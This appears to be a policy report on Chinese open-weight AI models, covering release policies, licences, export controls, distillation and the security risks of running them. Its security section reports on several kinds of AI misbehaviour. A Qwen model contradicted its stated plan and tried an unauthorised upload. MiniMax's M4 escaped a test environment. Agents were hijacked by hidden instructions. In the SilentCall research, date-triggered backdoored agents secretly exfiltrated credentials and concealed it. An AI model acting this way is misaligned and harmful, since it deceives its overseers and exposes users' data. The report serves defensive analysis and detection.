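Some developers have already become less open. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, and by early December Z.ai had not confirmed that it would publish the weights of GLM-5.4. This may only be a delay, since Moonshot took eleven days to publish the weights of Kimi K3.

Developers have a commercial reason to limit open-weight releases. Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud sell cheap "Coding Plans" that run open models, according to the developer site BestHub. These plans undercut the companies that trained the models, so larger companies with more chips collect revenue from models that others paid to train. MiniMax has responded with a tighter licence, under which self-hosted coding, personal development and non-profit or academic research remain free.

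Publishing weights also has commercial value, particularly for a little-known company. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China. The advantage probably shrinks once a developer is well known. That fits the formal model described earlier, in which keeping an AI model closed becomes profitable once it is good enough. But while DeepSeek and Moonshot keep publishing strong models, Alibaba cannot charge much for a closed one.

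DeepSeek says it will stay open, but with conditions. Under its 3 December policy, detailed in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | Ability in a risk domain | Condition for publishing the weights |
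|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without safety filters, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

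L3 matters most for American flagship prices, because a model that matches the best closed ones would hold those prices down most. But the tiers are based only on dangerous abilities, so a model could equal Claude at office work and still be L1 if it lagged in hacking and the other three domains. Cybersecurity is the domain most likely to push a model above L1. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second on Artificial Analysis' cyber index in October, so a successor could easily fall into L2 or L3.

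The policy leaves DeepSeek a lot of discretion. It relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. 刘 doubts that voluntary safety commitments will hold when they conflict with commercial interests. If DeepSeek wanted to keep its best model for paying customers, it could also cite the policy as its reason.

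MiniMax found that M4 could break published encryption schemes and escape from a test environment. It removed some abilities from the public version and will supply them only to a limited set of approved research institutions in China, according to Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. If other developers do the same, buyers will still get strong models for ordinary work but not for security research.

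### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. The licence also sets two thresholds and places conditions on companies that resell access.

- A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months.
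- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to internal use, or to customers who access K3 through Moonshot's own products or certified partners. "Model as a Service" means selling access that gives customers real control over the inputs, parameters or training data. It does not cover finished products with a model built into particular features, or services that only forward requests to a model hosted by someone else. Harvey, which built its legal model Tenet on K3, probably sells a finished product in this sense.

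The resale threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected calls it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. A company above the threshold also needs an agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", not just resale, so a large cloud company that sells model access would need one even to build K3 into its own shopping assistant.

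The resale condition is new. The K2 licence of July 2025 required only that the model's name be displayed (Willison, 2026). Reuters has reported that Moonshot is asking for up to 30 percent of revenue in some agreements, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal.

A revenue share raises a host's break-even price. If a task costs the host $1 to run and Moonshot takes 30 percent of the price, the host must charge $1 / 0.7, or $1.43. In the pricing model set out earlier, that 43-cent increase would let the American leader charge about 21 cents more per task. The gap in quality usually affects the leader's price more. The greater danger to competition is that Moonshot can choose its hosts and exclude any that would undercut it.

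A contract also creates a business relationship that governments can prohibit. A host can download an MIT-licensed model without dealing with anyone in China, but a host with a K3 agreement does business with Moonshot. If US sanctions made that business illegal, American cloud companies would have to stop selling K3, even if downloading it remained legal.

Moonshot had so few chips that it paused new sign-ups after the K3 launch, and it needed other companies to help meet demand. The licence therefore looks like an attempt to earn something when those companies serve the model, which is a more promising basis for future releases than giving the revenue away.

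### What Beijing has said and done

In July 2026 Chinese officials seemed to favour both openness and restriction. Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future models. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. In May, legal experts writing in a Supreme People's Court journal had proposed a simple filing for basic open tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either a ban on release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive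 models.

Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that many observers read too much into this line by taking it as a promise that Chinese releases would continue. The second of Xi's four views on AI development called for stronger awareness of risk and for "security and controllability". The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

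Webster's stronger evidence is that the Chinese government, which can stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It evidently found the risk acceptable. It also had reasons to welcome the releases, since open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies and challenge the high prices of American rivals. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees.

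Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to end open releases for the reason people often suggest, that dissidents could use the models, because the government already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to organise and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason, but judged in August that the threat had not yet been enough to change policy, partly because American and British testers had rated Chinese models well behind on hacking.

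That judgement may already be out of date. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including the automatic generation of malicious code and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

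China's draft export controls treat published weights more strictly than access over the internet. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains that selling a model through an API, an app or a website would stay outside the controls, while deploying a controlled model abroad could need a licence. An American firm that refuses to send its data to China would therefore lose more than one willing to buy from DeepSeek directly.

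Stan reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV gave the thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters), MiniMax's M4 (2.7 trillion) and Alibaba's largest Qwen (2.4 trillion) all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, does not, but it might meet one of the others. The models that put the most pressure on American flagships are therefore the most likely to need permission.

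Chinese developers may find it easy to get permission to release their models abroad. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that licensing would be simplified for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters have had to register since 16 October, although the final rules have not been issued. A CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license abroad, but neither company had confirmed this to Reuters. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro under the interim rules in early November, and on 27 November People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, presented the release as a Chinese achievement.

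Chinese developers still have to keep officials informed. A speaker on the ChinaTalk podcast described releasing a frontier model without warning the government as "very bold and self-destructive behavior". The government will most likely approve the strongest models case by case and let developers release smaller ones freely. Ending open releases abruptly would mean giving up an international success that state media celebrate, and the government would probably do it only after a serious cyberattack on Chinese targets.

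### Chips and computing

American export controls on advanced chips limit how many models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve. In March, some of Moonshot's business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity, CnTechPost reported. MiniMax's founder blamed a shortage of computing power for M4's weaknesses.

US export controls on chips have two opposite effects on open releases. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers gains from releasing its model openly, because other companies can then run it. But the shortage also slows the developer's next model and makes it weaker. If Washington relaxed the controls, Chinese models would probably improve faster, but their developers would have more reason to keep them closed because they could serve all their customers themselves.

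Chinese companies can work around the controls by using computers abroad, and Beijing's October draft would make licensing easier for firms that run their own data centres overseas. An American rule against renting chips remotely to Chinese firms would close part of that route. Companies that cannot buy enough good chips in China would suffer most. DeepSeek published results on domestic chips in early December, and shares in 14 companies linked to Huawei's Ascend processors rose by their daily limit, according to Yicai. Investors seem to believe that Chinese chips can replace some American ones.

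### Distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, including Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026), so a Chinese developer that wants their outputs in bulk has to hide who it is. The House committees say that major developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do so.

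Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it looks for patterns of use that suggest distillation, checks accounts more strictly, shares information with other companies and tries to make its models' outputs less useful for training a rival. These measures cannot work perfectly, because a request sent to train another model can look just like an ordinary customer's.

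In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, usually on their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service. Chinese models come with similar terms. For example, the American data company Databricks forbids customers to use the outputs of Moonshot's Kimi models to train a competing system.

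People who accept that distillation happened disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to it. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answers, since a larger role for distillation strengthens the American case for restrictions and weakens Chinese claims to originality.

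US officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that open source was "not open season on American IP". Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls it technically weak and quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Fable 5 went on sale only about a month before K3, which left very little time to collect outputs and train on them. Lambert's argument does not rule out that K3 was trained on the outputs of older American models.

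Zhipu's September result is harder to explain by distillation. Its model reportedly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, at building cyberattacks. Zhipu is therefore unlikely to have had many of Mythos Preview's outputs, though it could still have trained on those of GPT-5.5 or publicly available Claude models. Distillation also does not explain the low running costs of Chinese models, which come largely from their design. Nvidia's reliance on DeepSeek's work suggests some of that design is original.

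On this evidence, distillation probably shortens Chinese developers' lag behind American ones and makes training cheaper, but they would keep producing strong models without it. If American companies blocked it, Chinese models would probably come out later and do worse on unfamiliar work, though Chinese developers could still learn from one another's published models.

### The weights already published

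Downloaded copies keep working whatever happens to new releases. If DeepSeek went bankrupt, its own API would disappear, but every host could keep selling V4 Pro under the MIT licence. The K3 licence has no expiry date and does not allow Moonshot to withdraw it, although hosts that need a separate agreement also depend on that contract. Beijing's draft does not control technology that is already public. An end to distillation or to chip supplies in China would not affect a model running on an American server.

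If new releases stopped, the existing weights would lose value as they became outdated. They contain no knowledge of events or software newer than their training data, though companies can add some by training them further, as Cursor and Harvey have done with Kimi models. Hosts would also drop old models as demand fell.

CAISI's ratings give a rough idea of how fast American models are improving. OpenAI gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5, which DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched, and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the best American model would gain another 650 points in a year. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves 1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 12 percent of the time, and a model 650 points stronger than GPT-5.5 about 86 percent of the time. If nobody released a better open model in that year, the developer of the best American model would have no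 open competitor for such work.

The frontier model's premium would grow much less on easy work. On the $2 support tickets in the earlier example, it could grow only from 8 cents to 24 cents, even if the model became perfect. On the $200 porting job, it could grow from $68 to as much as $112.

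## Security and reliability risks of running a Chinese model

American officials who want to restrict Chinese models usually cite security as a reason. They are concerned about several hazards, and where each one arises depends on who runs the model. For instance, blocking DeepSeek's website keeps prompts out of China but does nothing about a fault in the weights, because an American host uses a copy of the same weights. The table sorts the hazards to a firm by how it uses the model.

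| Hazard | Developer's service in China | US host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Yes, in normal operation | Only if an agent sends it | Only if an agent sends it |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes, from the weights and from filters | Yes, from the weights | Yes, unless further training removes it |
| Weak refusal of harmful requests | Depends on the weights and the developer's filters | Depends on the weights and the host's filters | Depends on the weights and the user's filters |
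| Agents obeying hostile instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted hidden behaviour | Possible, and the developer can change the model at any time | Possible, in a fixed copy | Possible, in a fixed copy that the user can test |
| Loss of support | The service can stop at once | The host may drop the model | The copy keeps working but ages |

Published weights also put people who never use the models at risk, because criminals can download a model as easily as companies can. A ban on corporate use would not reduce that risk.

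### Data reaching China

A Chinese developer receives every prompt that customers send to its own service. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that China's National Intelligence Law requires such companies to assist the state. The House Select Committee on the CCP, in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a US-designated Chinese military company. According to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products because the company has servers in China and Chinese authorities could gain access to sensitive American data.

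Running the same model in the United States removes most of this exposure. The House committees, which favour restrictions, accept that doing so substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, IANS reported. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* similarly notes that a model on a firm's own premises cannot transmit data to China by itself. The weights are only numbers, so some other program has to open the connection.

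Agents complicate this because they come with programs that can open connections. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) objects that firms relying on American hosting treat the network as the threat, although the agent holds the tools. In the best-known example, which Cohere reported in October, Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools, then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address, according to Wes (2026) in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

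Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) reports that the security company replayed the moment 64 times and that the destinations varied. A developer trying to steal data would more likely have trained the model to use an address the developer controlled, so the variation suggests the model was making up plausible commands. Either way, the model acted against its own stated plan, and a less careful user might have lost real data. Firms need to limit what agents can connect to, whichever country the model comes from, since Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

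### Censorship and slanted answers

Censorship can enter a model's answers through the text it learns from, through later training that shapes its replies, or through filters that screen those replies, according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek. Running the weights outside the developer's servers avoids the developer's filters but doesn't remove any censorship the model learned in training.

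The American security company CrowdStrike ran the raw DeepSeek R1 model without outside filters for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) and showed that some of the model's censorship is in the weights. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases. It would draw up a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then reply only that it could not help.

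In the peer-reviewed study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused less than 3 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

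The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general weakness does not explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu caution that this does not prove regulation caused the refusals. DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in the study released after 2023, so the results may not describe Kimi or GLM today.

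An American firm will mostly use a model in English, and the evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models show less censorship and propaganda in English. Pan and Xu found fewer refusals in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. CAISI tested DeepSeek in September 2025 with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics and found Communist Party narratives in both its English and Chinese answers, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models. But in CAISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese and only 7 percent in English.

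Further training sometimes removes the slant. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. But in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". The outcome probably depends on what else the new developer trained the model on, so a buyer needs to test the particular derivative.

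American models have slants too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how favourably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. It found differences between Chinese and Western models, and significant differences among the American ones over progressive values. The Chinese case is nonetheless more serious because the state requires the restrictions. These restrictions matter most to firms that use a model for news, teaching or research. Restricted topics will rarely come up when a model summarises calls about holiday rentals.

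### Harmful requests and hostile instructions

The most quoted security figures on Chinese models come from CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of calling DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore also apply to models that are self-hosted or run by American hosts.

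One test used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its rules. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

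These two weaknesses harm different people. If a customer-service bot answers a malicious request, the firm running it may face embarrassment or legal trouble, but the main victim is whoever the requester goes on to attack. Hijacking directly harms the firm that runs the agent by putting its data and accounts at risk. Hosting the model in the United States does not help, because the hostile instructions arrive in ordinary emails and documents.

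Newer Chinese models are better on both counts. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with four attacker goals and three routes (emails, calendar entries and documents), and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also appeared to hold out longer than other open models against an automated system that keeps improving its attacks, though not as long as the closed American models. That test covered only one goal and one route. The 12-fold figure describes a model from May 2025, not Chinese models in general.

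GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten long exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

Part of that difference comes from filters, not the models themselves. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' safety filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers without a filter. Hosts can add their own filters, but not all do. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found an active filter on the first-party K3 service and none on an outside host running the official weights. An American firm that leaves the Chinese service for another host may therefore get better protection of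 its data but worse screening of harmful requests.

### Insecure code

CrowdStrike also tested whether political words in a prompt make R1 write worse code. Its researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank or a company based in Taiwan, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model checked the resulting code for vulnerabilities, with 91 percent accuracy on 85 samples that a person had also graded.

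When the prompt did not describe the customer, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. Lawfare noted that a Western open model did so 16 percent of the time, so the two were close on ordinary work. When the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. That is a rise of about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports as a relative increase of almost 50 percent.

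Each description produced only 250 replies, so an 8-point difference is a little over twice its standard error. Among 121 descriptions, a few gaps of that size would appear by chance. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked the model for a Uyghur community website, and every version had severe flaws. In the version CrowdStrike describes, anyone could open the administrators' page. The flaws in a football fan club's site were much milder.

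CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject also changes unrelated behaviour. A model trained to treat "Uyghurs" as something bad may behave badly in general when the word appears in a prompt.

*The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen had four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 write software for a neutral user and for the US government. Three of the Chinese models produced more flaws for the government than for the neutral user. The increase was about 130 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and smaller for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude wrote safer code for the government. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports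 that Qwen3-Coder's code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score in the Booz Allen test, lower than Claude's. That is hard to reconcile with a national policy of sabotage, and Booz Allen does not claim to have found backdoors. The results give firms choosing a coding model a reason to test each one with the prompts they will actually use. The faults are in the weights, so changing hosts does not help, but reviewing and scanning the code does. Firms should do this with code from any model. Leaving the customer's name out of the prompt may also help, although a coding agent can often infer it from the files.

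### Behaviour planted in training

A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular cue, such as a phrase or a date. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Ordinary testing would miss it unless the testers happened to use the cue.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to work as software agents that behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents carried out each request correctly but also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. They did so on at least 99.6 percent of requests, and in the main test of 1,000 requests their replies never mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned it more than 90 percent of the time when shown the same upload in its own history, so the omission came from the training. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger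 poisoned model's average score was within 0.6 points of the original's.

Three detection methods worked. The most practical one checks each action before the agent carries it out and needs no access to the weights. A small, fast classifier screens every action. When it flags one as suspicious, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the action. In a test with 10,007 actions, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of the legitimate ones. At that rate, a firm whose agents take 10,000 legitimate actions a day would get about 173 false alarms daily. All the malicious actions in the test were the same, so the result does not show how well the monitor would catch a variety of attacks.

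Anyone with the weights can also run the model with its randomness turned up, which can make the hidden behaviour appear without the cue. One poisoned model showed the behaviour on about 1.3 percent of ordinary requests, so 300 requests would expose it roughly 98 percent of the time, provided the tester recognised the malicious action. Extra training that concealed the behaviour more effectively halved that rate. Only a large model-sharing site or a safety team could use the remaining method, which is to compare the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way.

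Other researchers have had partial success at finding backdoor triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of a trigger phrase directly from a modified model's weights, often ranking it first among tens of thousands of possible tokens. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's answers back to it as new questions. This revealed four of 11 kinds of planted trigger in a Qwen model, three in Mistral's, two in IBM's Granite, one each in Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi, and none in Google's Gemma. These figures overstate how well the method would work against a careful attacker, because trigger prompts made up 80 percent of the user messages in the training data and such an attacker would use far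 fewer.

The methods that compare weights need a trusted original. They can show a firm what a stranger changed in a modified version of Llama or Qwen, but they help little if the firm suspects Alibaba itself, because then there is no clean Qwen to compare with. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that outsiders cannot necessarily audit an open-weight model, since the weights do not reveal what the developer put into the training data. Further training may not remove planted behaviour, which survived safety training in a 2024 experiment that *SilentCall* builds on.

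A buyer can still test and control an open-weight model more fully than a closed one. A firm can run the weights offline, probe them as often as it likes and keep a copy that will not change after testing. A customer of a closed service, Chinese or American, can inspect only its answers and has to trust the seller.

### Has anyone found a backdoor in a major Chinese model?

As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises reporting by the technology site Rest of World. Gradient Flow reported that the security firm HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no country-specific backdoor.

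The autumn's public findings still do not establish a backdoor in a Chinese model. The Qwen upload in October was the most suspicious incident, but Wes still considered the backdoor a hypothesis on 12 November, after Check Point's replays. Booz Allen's evidence does not show one either. In their 20 November report, the House committees warned only of a possibility, that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their classified annex may contain more.

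This is less reassuring than it sounds, because *SilentCall* shows that a backdoor can pass ordinary tests and that the available detection methods miss many. But a developer that published a backdoor would leave permanent evidence on thousands of other people's computers, and would lose most of its foreign customers if the backdoor were discovered. A backdoor in a major Chinese release seems possible but unproven. For most firms, hijacked agents and careless code are more likely to cause losses.

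The same doubt applies to American and European open models, which anyone can poison and upload under a new name. A firm checking a model's origin should look at who published the particular file as well as the original developer's country.

### Losing support and updates

A firm can lose access to a Chinese developer's API overnight, but weights it has already downloaded keep working. Those weights become outdated and keep their weaknesses, because developers seldom fix a published model and instead release a new one. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking doesn't protect a firm still running DeepSeek R1, and if releases stopped, no newer, safer Chinese models would follow.

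The House committees compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. Replacing a model usually takes little time and is much easier than replacing a radio on a mast, but DoorDash told the committees that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, IANS reported. The comparison works better for derivatives of Chinese models, which are harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

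### Risks to the public

American rules on corporate use of Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

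A model's refusals offer little protection once its weights are public. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Even with its safeguards in place, Kimi K3 attempted offensive hacking in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

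American open models have the same flaw. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, users can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model, which would make a dangerous release impossible to reverse. In a pilot benchmark described in the article, almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help to people planning terrorism, despite the models' safeguards. A model's nationality matters here mainly because the strongest open models are Chinese. The House committees report that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model so far.

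Only decisions made before publication can keep a dangerous model from criminals. DeepSeek's release tiers and MiniMax's removal of some hacking abilities from the public M4 both attempt this, and both depend on the companies' own judgement. Barring Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests would not remove the copies attackers already have.

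## What governments restrict and what the law can reach

No American law or order in force in early December 2026 stops a private company from running a Chinese open-weight model. Existing restrictions apply to government agencies and their contractors, state employees, and companies that send technology to China. Members of Congress have proposed further restrictions, and officials have reportedly discussed new measures, including requiring companies to disclose which Chinese models they use.

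### The federal order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products from their systems. Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order 2026-01 is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes it at length. The order covers products from DeepSeek and its affiliates, as well as "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not apply to national security systems. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

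The order's words "products" and "implementations" most probably cover weights that an agency runs on its own computers. A published model is a DeepSeek product in the ordinary sense. A chatbot that a contractor builds on a downloaded copy is a service developed using a DeepSeek implementation, even if the server is in Virginia. Mullin's list of risks includes that "the models themselves may contain malware", which would be irrelevant if the order were aimed only at the Chinese website. His other reasons concern DeepSeek's servers in China, its account registration and its iPhone app, none of which affects a self-hosted copy. An agency could cite that when asking for an exception, but it would struggle to argue that the order does not apply.

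Officials could apply the same wording more broadly than DHS intended. A strict official could decide that Nvidia's Nemotron, an American model trained partly with DeepSeek's models, is a product developed using DeepSeek implementations and remove it from federal systems. A narrower reading would cover only products that contain DeepSeek's code or weights.

Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides each request. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. Agencies presumably received their copies in July, but a vendor whose product contained DeepSeek may have learned of the order too late to ask an agency to apply.

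Mullin's order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it would not have prevented the use of an Alibaba model that Reuters reported in September. A US government website was using the model to help people search proposed federal regulations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

### Narrower bans at home and abroad

The table lists the main American measures in force.

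| Date | Who acted | What the measure restricts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce Department | Exports of American technology to Zhipu (Entity List) |
| January 2025 | US Navy | Use of DeepSeek by its personnel |
| January and February 2025 | Texas, New York and Virginia | DeepSeek on state government devices |
| December 2025 | Congress | DeepSeek on defence and intelligence systems |
| 24 July 2026, published 20 October | DHS | DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies |
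| 16 November 2026 | Commerce Department | Remote use of advanced American chips by Chinese AI firms |

Virginia's order of 11 February 2025 bans DeepSeek's AI on state-owned devices and networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) says the ban covers both downloading and using DeepSeek's AI, so the order covers the model weights as well as the app. It applies to anyone on a state wireless network, which would include a visitor with a personal laptop. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills in early 2025 that named "other Chinese AI models" along with DeepSeek.

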